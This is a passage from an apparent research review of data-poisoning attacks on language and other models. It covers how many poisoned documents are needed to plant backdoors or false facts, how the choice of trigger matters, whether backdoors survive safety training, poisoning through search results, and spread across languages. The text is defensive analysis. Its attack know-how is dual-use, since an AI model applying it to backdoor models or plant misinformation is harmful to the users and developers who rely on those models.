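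*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) uses a similar argument to show how a small overall poison rate can be large locally. Its proof constructs a learning problem with *d* separate parts. If the attacker concentrates on one part, an overall poison rate of η becomes a rate of dη in that part. The proof shows that every learner's expected extra error is then at least √(dη)/16. With 1,000 parts and an overall rate of 0.01%, the local rate is 10% and the extra error is at least about 2%.

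The conjecture covers changing the answer to one known input, so it does not give the amount of poison needed to corrupt everything a model says in a rare language. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that one set of poisoned examples may be unable to change many different answers at once. An attacker with a broad aim may therefore need far more poison than the tolerance for a single fact suggests.

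### Targets that differ for other reasons

Some inputs are much easier to poison than others, even when their categories have the same number of clean examples. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues attacked test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten equally large categories. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training data to try to make a model give one image a particular wrong label. Attacks on 100 images of planes succeeded 79% of the time on average. They succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of image and wrong label, but less than 40% of the time for 17%.

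To predict which images would be vulnerable, the researchers trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each model labelled an image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane images that the models classified most consistently, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified least consistently. That difference may be somewhat inflated, because a clean model already gave the attacker's label in 13% of all the combinations of image and wrong label that the researchers examined.

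The difference persisted at higher poison rates. In a smaller test, raising the rate from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success on the most consistently classified images only from 64% to 73%. A rate of 0.1% was enough for 70% success on the least consistently classified ones.

These results could still reflect rarity within a category, since a plane photographed from an unusual angle may have few similar training images. But difficulty in learning can't simply be treated as a measure of rarity. Xu and colleagues measured how hard each image was to learn, not how many similar images the training set contained. Their measure also failed on TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training images per category. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of attempts against the most consistently classified images and 25% against the least consistently classified. The researchers suspect that the models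 had not learned the categories well enough for the measure to be reliable.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for properties that make subgroups vulnerable. They used simple linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight boundary, and measured how much poisoned data it took to make a classifier misclassify half of a subgroup. Almost every subgroup was easy to attack when the two categories overlapped heavily. When they were well separated, vulnerability depended more on the subgroup, including its position.

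The best predictor of how easy a subgroup was to attack was how much worse a classifier would fit the clean data if it got that subgroup wrong. If the fit would be only slightly worse, the attack was easy. Having few clean samples in the subgroup should help the attacker, because the classifier would get fewer examples wrong. But if the subgroup lies far from the classifier's decision boundary, moving the boundary past it would also cause errors on many other inputs.

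Gupta and colleagues report that Rose and colleagues found no correlation between a subgroup's size and its vulnerability. This is important evidence against predicting vulnerability from the number of clean samples alone, but it may not apply well to large neural networks. A large network can change its answer for one small group without moving the boundary for everyone else, which a linear classifier cannot do. Experiments that plant false facts about famous and obscure subjects in language models are a closer test.

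### Sparse data and general quality

Poison can also reduce a model's overall quality without targeting any subject. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different poison rates and measured how much worse each one predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and *a* varied with model size and training time. The measured values of *a* were usually not whole numbers, whereas standard smooth models of learning would generally give an exponent of 2, so that doubling the poison rate would quadruple the damage.

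To explain this, they analysed a simplified learning problem with an exact solution. The learner has many separate quantities to learn, and each training example gives information about only one. Some clean examples carry unusually large values, which are more common when a parameter *q* is smaller. The learner caps the influence of any one example at τ. A higher cap preserves more of the information in extreme clean examples but gives each poisoned example more influence.

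When each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can shift the learned value by an amount proportional to τ. The squared error is then proportional to τ², and the share of quantities affected is proportional to ε. Leaving out constants, the total damage is

τ^(−q) + ετ²

The first term is the clean information lost to the cap, and the second is the effect of the poison. The best cap balances them, so τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)). Substituting this into either term gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

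When each quantity has many clean examples, poison affects all the quantities, but only slightly. Its average influence is proportional to ετ, and the damage is

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

With plentiful data, the best cap is proportional to ε^(−1/q) and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q), where ε is the poison rate. For *q* = 2, the damage exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with sparse data. Reducing the poison rate by a factor of 100 would therefore reduce the damage by a factor of 100 with plentiful data, but only by a factor of 10 with sparse data.

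According to the theory, a little poison can be especially harmful when clean data are sparse, because there are too few clean examples to dilute it. But plentiful data lose their advantage when *q* is below about 1.24, where the exponent becomes smaller with plentiful data than with sparse data.

This result does not directly support the poisoning claim. The theory concerns average quality, not the success of a targeted attack, and applying it to language models requires further assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not established. The theory also treats all the quantities as equally common, so it compares sparse datasets with plentiful ones. To model a rare language inside a mostly English dataset, it would have to give some quantities far fewer clean examples than others.

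## Backdoors tied to rare triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that almost nobody else writes, such as an invented word. If so, adding clean data on other subjects should do little to protect the model, and the largest pretraining experiment on backdoors is consistent with this. But a trigger that is rare as a whole can fail if the model relies on a common part of it. The rarest triggers are also not always the easiest to plant.

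### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. Anthropic's figure of 250 documents comes from this experiment. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every version three times.

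The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers tested the models by having them continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250 or 500. The table shows the results for 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column gives approximate values from a chart that Anthropic published.

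| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned data, about 22 times that of the largest, but showed the weakest effect. With 500 poisoned documents, the effect was similar across all four model sizes by the end of training. In the two largest sizes, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the minimum needed to backdoor these models may be well below 250.

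Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution of poisoned documents in their larger datasets. The 600-million-parameter models are evidence that this isn't the full explanation. With model size fixed, the dataset grew fourfold, from half to double the standard amount, and the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It made no difference whether they started from a copy saved a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through or near the end.

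The grouping of the poisoned examples mattered somewhat. Models learn from examples in batches, making one update per batch. When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates, but they did not test this.

### Fine-tuning

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor with more than 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

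For the GPT-3.5 results, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

where *n* is the total number of training examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, 80% success takes about 32 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 37 when *n* is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 in the actual experiments, possibly because the published constants are rounded. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the data similarly well. Still, the formula shows how weak the effect of dataset size was, since a dataset 100 times larger adds only about five poisoned examples to the requirement.

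The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, mattered much more. With 1,000 training examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The hundredfold increase in the Llama experiment came only from adding harmless instructions. For every poisoned example, the researchers included just one clean example of the model refusing a harmful request without the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that harmless instructions barely weaken the backdoor, but not what thousands of extra refusals would do. Those might weaken it, or they might help the model distinguish triggered requests from ordinary ones, since clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor.

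### The trigger as an empty region

One way to interpret these results is to treat all inputs containing the trigger as a separate region. If the trigger never appears in clean text, that region has no clean examples, however much clean text the developer adds. Nightshade, by contrast, attacked concepts that each had clean pictures.

This interpretation is plausible, but it goes beyond what Souly and colleagues tested, because they used one fixed trigger in each setting and never varied how often it appeared in clean text. To test it directly, researchers could vary the number of clean documents that contain the trigger while keeping the poisoned documents the same. If the interpretation is right, 250 poisoned documents should fail to install the backdoor once the trigger is common enough in clean text.

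Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, came closer to such a test by comparing different triggers in models of DNA. DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters (A, C, G and T), and a model can learn to continue it much as a language model continues a sentence. The backdoor made a model follow the trigger with a fixed, biologically implausible sequence. The researchers used three triggers:

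- a TATA box, a motif found near the start of many genes;
- a CTCF motif, where a protein that helps organize DNA attaches;
- a sequence that appears nowhere in the training corpus.

They planted each trigger in two models, GENERator and a small version of Evo 2. Evo 2 treats each letter of DNA as a token, while GENERator splits DNA into six-letter tokens. The table shows how many exact copies of each trigger the original corpus contained, and how much of the training data the researchers had to poison before the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

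| Model | Trigger | Exact copies | Poisoned share at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | TATA box | 17 | Between 0.63% and 0.76% |
| Evo 2 | CTCF motif | 3 | About 0.6% |
| Evo 2 | Absent sequence | 0 | About 0.69% |
| GENERator | TATA box | 462 | Never reached, even at 2% |
| GENERator | CTCF motif | 2 | About 0.55% |
| GENERator | Absent sequence | 0 | About 0.80% |

### Why the TATA box failed in GENERator

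The researchers removed exact copies of the triggers from GENERator's clean training data, so all three had a clean count of zero. Unlike the other two, the TATA box still did not work, which suggests that an attacker needs more than an empty region.

Koilakos and colleagues trace the failure to the way GENERator splits the TATA box into two tokens. The second, ATATAT, is the third most common of the 4,096 possible six-letter tokens. It appears about 31 million times in the training data, usually followed by another ATATAT. In the attacker's roughly 27,000 poisoned examples, something else follows it. That is one poisoned example for every 1,150 natural occurrences of the trigger's final token, compared with one for every 224 with the CTCF motif and one for every 254 with the absent sequence.

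The comparison makes sense only if the model's prediction depends mostly on the final token. To check this, the researchers replaced one token of the trigger at a time and measured how much a clean model's prediction changed. Replacing ATATAT changed the prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing the token before it. For the absent sequence, replacing any of the four tokens had a large effect. After poisoning, the model gave the first block of the attacker's sequence a probability of about 0.2% following the TATA box and more than 99% following either of the other triggers.

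This is good evidence, though it does not fully isolate the cause. GENERator learned to produce the same attacker's sequence after the CTCF motif, so the sequence itself was not the obstacle. But GENERator and Evo 2 differ in size, architecture and training data as well as tokens, so the TATA box could have worked in Evo 2 for other reasons. Retraining GENERator with a similar trigger that ends in a rare block would be a more direct test.

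The frequency of the final token cannot explain every case either. In Evo 2, all three triggers worked even though each ends in a single-letter token that occurs billions of times. Evo 2 must have used a longer stretch of the trigger. The relevant count therefore seems to be how often clean data contains the part of the trigger that the model uses for its prediction. That part may be much more common than the whole trigger.

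### Rarer triggers are not always easier

The absent sequence needed about 15% more poison than the CTCF motif in Evo 2 and about 45% more in GENERator. This counts against a simple rule that rarer triggers are easier to plant.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The exact CTCF motif had only two or three copies in each corpus, so both triggers were extremely rare. The absent sequence also came with a harder task, because the model had to repeat a pattern of 20 or 24 letters after it but only the letter A after the CTCF motif. The harder pattern, rather than the trigger, may explain the extra poison.

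Counting only exact copies may also understate how populated a trigger's region is. When the researchers changed one letter of the CTCF trigger, the backdoor still activated 40% of the time in Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator. Natural DNA contains many near copies of the CTCF motif, so its region was probably less empty than the count of two or three exact copies would indicate. If so, the backdoor was easier to plant in the more populated region, perhaps because the models had already learned to recognize the motif.

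A realistic attack would probably need a higher percentage of poisoned data, because Koilakos and colleagues concentrated the poison late in training, which left less clean data afterwards to weaken the backdoor.

### Trigger frequency in code and film reviews

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, tested trigger words of different frequencies. They fine-tuned three small models to summarize code, with a backdoor that produced a false summary whenever the code contained a certain extra line. They varied only one word in that line, trying 96 words that each appeared in 0.1% to 1% of the training examples. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, ten of them poisoned.

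Rarer words worked slightly better as triggers. The correlation between frequency and success was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so frequency accounted for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation. The result for CodeT5+ was not statistically significant, but the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time with every word, so frequency could make little difference. Six symbols that never appeared in the clean data did better than the average word in 17 of 18 tests.

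Wang and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 and enlarged the dataset. With a fixed trigger, the attack's success rate stayed above 60% in CodeT5 and CodeT5+ for datasets of up to 300,000 examples, but fell to between 2% and 3% on the full dataset of 454,451. PLBART never learned the backdoor in this experiment. The researchers describe 20 examples as enough to implant a backdoor in the full dataset, but the highest success rate with any type of trigger was 14%.

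The drop may be partly due to the trigger being a line of ordinary code, in which even the rarest token appeared in about 1% of examples. Going from 300,000 examples to the full dataset would therefore add about 1,500 clean examples containing that token. But this doesn't explain why success held up between 100,000 and 300,000 examples and then collapsed. Twenty poisoned examples may be close to the minimum, where small differences in training decide whether the model learns the backdoor.

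As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, training settings could matter more than the trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack's average success rate dropped from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with a batch size of 32.

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (Yavuz and Gursoy, 2024) found a much larger effect of rarity in some of the older models it tested. The models were trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Yavuz and Gursoy poisoned 5% of the training reviews so that a phrase praising a male actor would make a model label a review as negative, and they tried four adjectives in the phrase. The table compares a simple logistic regression classifier with BERT and RoBERTa, two more modern language models.

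| Adjective | Occurrences in the original reviews | Success, simple classifier | Success, BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1,681 | 33% | 100% |
| powerful | 980 | 42% | 100% |
| capable | 433 | 91% | 100% |
| vigorous | 18 | 100% | 100% |

If Yavuz and Gursoy used the dataset's standard 25,000 training reviews, they poisoned 1,250 of them. That is fewer than the clean uses of "strong" but about 70 times the clean uses of "vigorous". The simple classifier's results therefore fit the idea that poisoned and clean examples compete. But the adjectives also differ in meaning. Reviewers may use "powerful" as praise more often than "vigorous", which would make "powerful" harder to turn into a negative signal.

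With this much poison, every adjective achieved a perfect score on BERT and RoBERTa, so the experiment could not detect whether rarity matters for modern models. Smaller amounts of poison would be a better test. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) did find that how common the trigger phrase was had little effect on the success of two earlier types of attack.

A rare trigger can be a disadvantage for the attacker if a developer later trains a new model to imitate the poisoned one. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that backdoors with rare triggers mostly don't carry over to the new model, while backdoors with triggers built from common words often do.

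### Surviving later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training. Clean data can weaken it even when the trigger never appears in that data. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poison. When they placed all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

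Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, followed backdoors through a fuller version of the process. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, including data meant to make the models safe. They tested four attacks separately:

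- writing gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating the user's prompt, including any private text in it, after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- favouring one product over another or stating a false fact, with no trigger.

Every attack except the one for harmful requests had a measurable effect after the later training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens.

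That share is a million tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the attack had no clear effect. The minimum is thus on a similar scale to that for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, which failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (about 420,000). The number of documents is harder to compare because the poisoned documents differed in length and format.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not make the models measurably less safe, but the trigger still often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full pretraining run.

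Souly and colleagues also had some success removing the German backdoor. They trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero in Pythia.

These results suggest that later training removes a backdoor most easily when that training directly opposes the planted behaviour. Safety data contain many harmful requests followed by refusals, and the German questions taught the models not to answer in German. Ordinary conversations do not teach a model to avoid writing gibberish after an unknown string. Neither team tested this explanation, and the backdoor for harmful requests could also have failed because Zhang and colleagues' models had limited ability.

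That failure is also weak evidence about larger models. In earlier work that both teams cite, researchers fine-tuned backdoors into models on purpose, and safety training often failed to remove them, particularly from the larger models. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether a near-constant number of documents would be enough to backdoor models above 13 billion parameters, or to cause behaviour more harmful than writing gibberish.

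## Planting false facts about well-known and obscure subjects

False facts concern subjects that clean documents also describe, whereas a backdoor trigger can be a string that appears in no clean document. If poisoned samples mainly have to outweigh clean ones, false facts should be easier to plant about obscure subjects than about well-known ones. The most direct test in text found this, although well-known subjects were also easy to corrupt. A second study reports that common facts shifted more than specialized ones, but with little evidence.

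### Poison pills

Peng and colleagues ran the first test on their ten pairs of popular and obscure topics, such as Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They made what they call *poison pills* by changing one detail (a date, a place or a name) in true texts about each topic. One of these texts changes the year Nvidia was founded from 1993 to 1990. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the altered facts and asked it about them repeatedly.

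With 200 poisoned samples, the model's error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points on popular topics and 53.6 points on obscure ones. The researchers estimate that an attack on an obscure topic needs about 40% fewer poisoned samples to do the same damage, for example about 120 instead of 200.

Peng and colleagues report the same figures in their February 2025 preprint and in the version published that December. Both abstracts describe the gap as a relative increase of 54.6%, but the two error rates differ by 18.7 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 53.6%.

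The researchers subtracted the errors that the model made before the attack, so models' usually weaker knowledge of obscure topics does not explain the gap. A high starting error rate also leaves less room for an increase. A bigger weakness is that they measured popularity by search traffic and page views. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on Wikipedia and counted the passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. These counts tracked the models' accuracy better than page views did.

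The damage was hard to notice. After 250 poisoned samples on popular topics, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen only from 68.3 to 67.1. Peng and colleagues also asked 200 people to tell authentic facts from altered ones. The participants were right 44% of the time, and their accuracy was about 20% higher on popular topics. Human reviewers may be least reliable on obscure subjects, which are also the easiest to poison.

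### Adding unrelated clean text

In practice, poisoned text would be mixed with clean text. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 or 99 clean passages for every poisoned one. Errors still increased more on obscure topics than on popular ones. The clean text weakened the attack, since errors never increased by more than 40 points.

The clean passages came from WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Adding them lowered the poison rate, but they were not chosen to include honest text about the topics under attack. The test therefore shows that general text gives only limited protection. It did not measure how much 1,000 honest documents about Lattice Semiconductor would help.

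Poisoning was more effective when the errors were consistent. Peng and colleagues compared poison pills with two less consistent attacks, one that scattered random errors through a text and one that added noise around the targeted error. With 99 clean passages per poisoned one, poison pills raised errors on popular topics by 33% more than the first attack and 25% more than the second. On obscure topics, they raised errors by 65% and 53% more.

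To explain this, the researchers treat part of the model as a matrix *W*. It turns a key *k*, which might represent "the year Nvidia was founded", into a value *Wk*, which represents the answer. One training step on a false answer *v* changes the output for that key by

γ‖k‖²(v − Wk)

where γ sets the step size. Suppose γ‖k‖² is 0.1. Each step then closes 10% of the remaining gap between the model's answer and the false one, and ten steps close about 65% of it. Samples that all give the same false answer push the model in one direction. Samples with different wrong answers push it in different directions and partly cancel out, which is also how Shan and colleagues explain the strength of consistent poison in image generators.

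### Are popular facts stored more than once?

That formula doesn't explain why obscure facts are easier to change. Peng and colleagues propose that training updates a model on a popular subject so often that several parts of the network come to encode the same fact. Poison may corrupt some of these copies while others survive. An obscure fact may have only one copy, so the model loses it more easily.

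If this is right, models with less spare capacity should be easier to poison. The researchers compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion), and compared compressed models with their originals. Developers can compress a model by *pruning*, which removes parts of the network, or by *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The table shows how much larger, in relative terms, the increase in errors was in the smaller or compressed models with 200 poisoned samples.

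| Comparison | Popular topics | Obscure topics |
|---|---|---|
| Small models against large ones | 37.2% | 63.6% |
| Compressed models against originals | 17.6% | 25.5% |

On obscure topics, the compressed Minitron 8B needed about 30% fewer poisoned samples than its 15-billion-parameter original to suffer the same damage. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in other pairs of original and compressed models, including Qwen2 72B and a version from which they had removed a block of layers.

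These results show that small and compressed models are more vulnerable, but they are only weak evidence for redundant storage. If obscure facts have no spare copies, removing spare copies should mainly harm popular facts. Instead, errors grew more on obscure topics in both comparisons. The hypothesis could still be true if popular facts have so many copies that losing a few hardly matters, but the researchers did not count copies or locate them in the network. They acknowledge that establishing the mechanism needs more work.

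Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in their attacks on subgroups, where larger models were more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. A large model could therefore look resistant only because fine-tuning changed it less.

Peng and colleagues' second hypothesis is that links to related subjects protect popular facts. The model connects "Nvidia" to graphics cards, gaming and AI, so it can still retrieve the right answer if one connection fails. The experiments suggest that popular topics have more of these links, because attacks on popular topics caused more errors about related subjects. An attack that raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points also raised errors about its competitor AMD by about 15. Attacks on obscure topics raised errors about the target by about 65 points, but errors about related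 subjects by less than 7.5.

Poisoning a popular topic together with a related popular one raised the damage by 26% compared with poisoning it alone. There was no such effect for obscure topics. Links to related topics may therefore protect a popular topic from an isolated attack but make it more vulnerable to a coordinated one.

### Layer of Truth

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied *continual pretraining*, in which developers train an existing model on new text. They collected 212 entities from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on 52 of these entities.

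The training text contained only statements about the 52 entities, in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia articles. The researchers varied the *poison ratio*, the share of these statements that were false. This ratio is not comparable with the poison rate of a whole dataset, which also includes text about other subjects.

The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The middle column is an estimate from the number of training steps, assuming that each training example contained one statement and that all 52 entities appeared equally often.

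| Poison ratio | False statements per entity | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 90 | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | About 450 | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | About 800 to 900 | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives a rate of over 55% for poison ratios from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show a rate that high only at ratios of 90% and above. At most ratios, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither the true claim nor the false one. When true and false statements were equally common, the true answer had a slight advantage overall, probably because the models had learned it in their original pretraining.

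Models often switched answers abruptly after a long period of little change. When the statements were all false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues also report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized or time-specific ones, which seems to contradict the poison pills experiment. They based this finding on a list of the questions that were most and least stable in nine training runs. They did not measure how common each fact was, either by document counts or by page views.

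The paper's examples do not clearly support the claim. Questions about the object that hockey players hit (a puck) and the fastest animal (the cheetah) both test common knowledge, yet the first was among the least stable and the second among the most stable. The cheetah result is also doubtful, because that fact appears to have shifted further than average. In a detailed case study, the model's preference for the right answer over "tiger" ended at −11.5, where a negative number favours the false answer. The average over all 52 questions was −7.3 in what appears to be the same model and condition.

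### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies differ too much for one to refute the other. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered facts about topics that differ greatly in popularity, while Churina and colleagues continued pretraining on facts that are mostly familiar from quizzes and school. The atomic number of gold may be more specialized than the name of a hockey puck, but both appear in a great many documents, and neither is as obscure as the history of a small chip maker.

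The teams also measured different outcomes. Peng and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Churina and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly a model preferred one of two answers. The size of a shift in preference doesn't determine whether the model's answer changes.

Neither experiment deliberately gave popular subjects more clean text in the training stage under attack. Any protection for popular facts therefore had to come mainly from earlier pretraining, as in the attacks on existing image generators, so an attack on pretraining itself might produce a larger gap between popular and obscure subjects. The poison pills experiment is the better evidence about rarity because it at least measured popularity and compared topics within the same field.

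However, hundreds of consistent false statements can overturn even very well-known facts, at least when they are introduced in training after the original pretraining. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about national capitals, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. With 500, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

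Direct questions can also exaggerate the effect of poison. Tian and Rizoiu had the models play a game in which a fixed rule chose a capital based on their yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. After training on false statements, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests, but its answers led to that city in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% after training on true statements. Across the eight models, training on false rather than true statements raised this rate by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Peng and colleagues tested only factual recall, so the gap between popular and obscure topics might differ in tasks that use the facts.

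Further training can lower a model's test scores even when all the text is true. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU than the original model, but only 0.3 points lower than a model trained on true ones. Churina and colleagues found that poison harmed commonsense reasoning, but further training may explain that harm too. Their 3-billion-parameter model lost an average of 12 to 16 points on one test with poisoned data, and 15 to 17 points by the later stages of training on clean data.

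### Medical misinformation and the 0.001% figure

Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. A US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), reports that even a small amount of false information could produce models that endanger patients. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The poisoned models still did well on standard tests, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* notes, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

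The 0.001% figure is a share of all the training data. If a medical topic made up 0.01% of a dataset, that much false text would equal a tenth of the honest text on the topic. But the result does not show that obscure medical topics are easier to poison than common ones, because that would require comparing the two.

The percentage also may not apply to datasets of other sizes. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

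*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports a similar pattern for false headlines about well-known entities. The attackers planted the headlines through user feedback, which developers can use to train a model on the answers people prefer. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect. If the same holds for medical claims, an attacker would need to poison much less than 0.001% of a very large dataset.

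### Learned in training or found by searching

Many chatbots search the web and add the text of the pages they find to the prompt before answering. A false claim on one of those pages can then affect the answer even if the model never learned it in training. Tian and Rizoiu give an early example from 2020, when Amazon opened an inquiry because its Alexa assistant had repeated antisemitic claims from misleading online sources.

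The remedy depends on whether the model learned the false claim in training or found it through search. If it learned the claim in training, it may repeat it even with search switched off, and the developer has to retrain or correct the model because deleting the original page will not help. A claim found through search should disappear once the search tool stops returning the page. Asking the question again without search is a useful first check, though a model might both have learned the claim in training and find it online.

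The amount of poison needed probably differs too. The training experiments above used hundreds of false statements, while a single page could be enough to mislead a chatbot that reads only a few search results. An obscure subject may have only a handful of honest pages, so a false one has less competition in those results. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a study of slanted documents in a searchable collection, accounts for this by measuring poison as a share of the original and added documents on each topic, leaving out the rest of the collection of more than 50,000 documents.

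Models also seem more likely to accept a false statement in the prompt when they have learned less about its subject. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) sampled 400 entities from four levels of Wikipedia popularity and swapped each one's facts with those of another entity of the same type. They put the altered facts in the prompt of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and asked it questions about them.

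| Popularity of the entity | Answers that followed the altered facts |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 92.3% |
| Highest quarter | 77.8% |

Only facts about the most popular entities were harder to change, and the model sometimes gave its memorized answer for them instead. Even for these entities, it used the altered facts more than three-quarters of the time. Among the other three groups, the least popular entities were not the easiest to change. Using the facts in the prompt is helpful when they are genuine updates but harmful when they are false.

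Gottesman and colleagues found a clearer relationship when they counted how often a subject and its true answer appeared together in the training text, instead of using the subject's popularity. They put a false statement, such as "the capital of France is Rome", before a question and checked whether the model repeated it. The model did so most often when the subject and true answer had rarely appeared together. This supports the idea that more clean mentions in training protect a fact, although the false statement was in the prompt and not in the training data.

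These experiments gave the model a single false statement directly, while a real search tool may return several pages that contradict each other. Crespin and colleagues also trained another version of the model to look up facts in a database and insert them directly into its answer. This version followed the altered facts at least 95.6% of the time at every level of popularity. With a tool like that, a false entry about a famous company would be almost as likely to reach the user as one about an obscure company.

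## Poisoning in one language and its effects in others

A low-resource language could be a weak point if attackers needed fewer poisoned examples there, or if the damage spread to languages with many more speakers. Experiments so far give little support for the first possibility. Backdoors do spread between languages, but how far depends heavily on the model, and in several experiments they spread more easily into rarer languages than out of them.

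### Equal amounts of poison in six languages

In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in six languages. In each run they poisoned one language with 600, 800 or 1,000 examples, so that a meaningless two-letter trigger would make the model rate a neutral sentence as toxic. The table shows how often the trigger worked in the poisoned language, with results for 600, 800 and 1,000 examples in that order.

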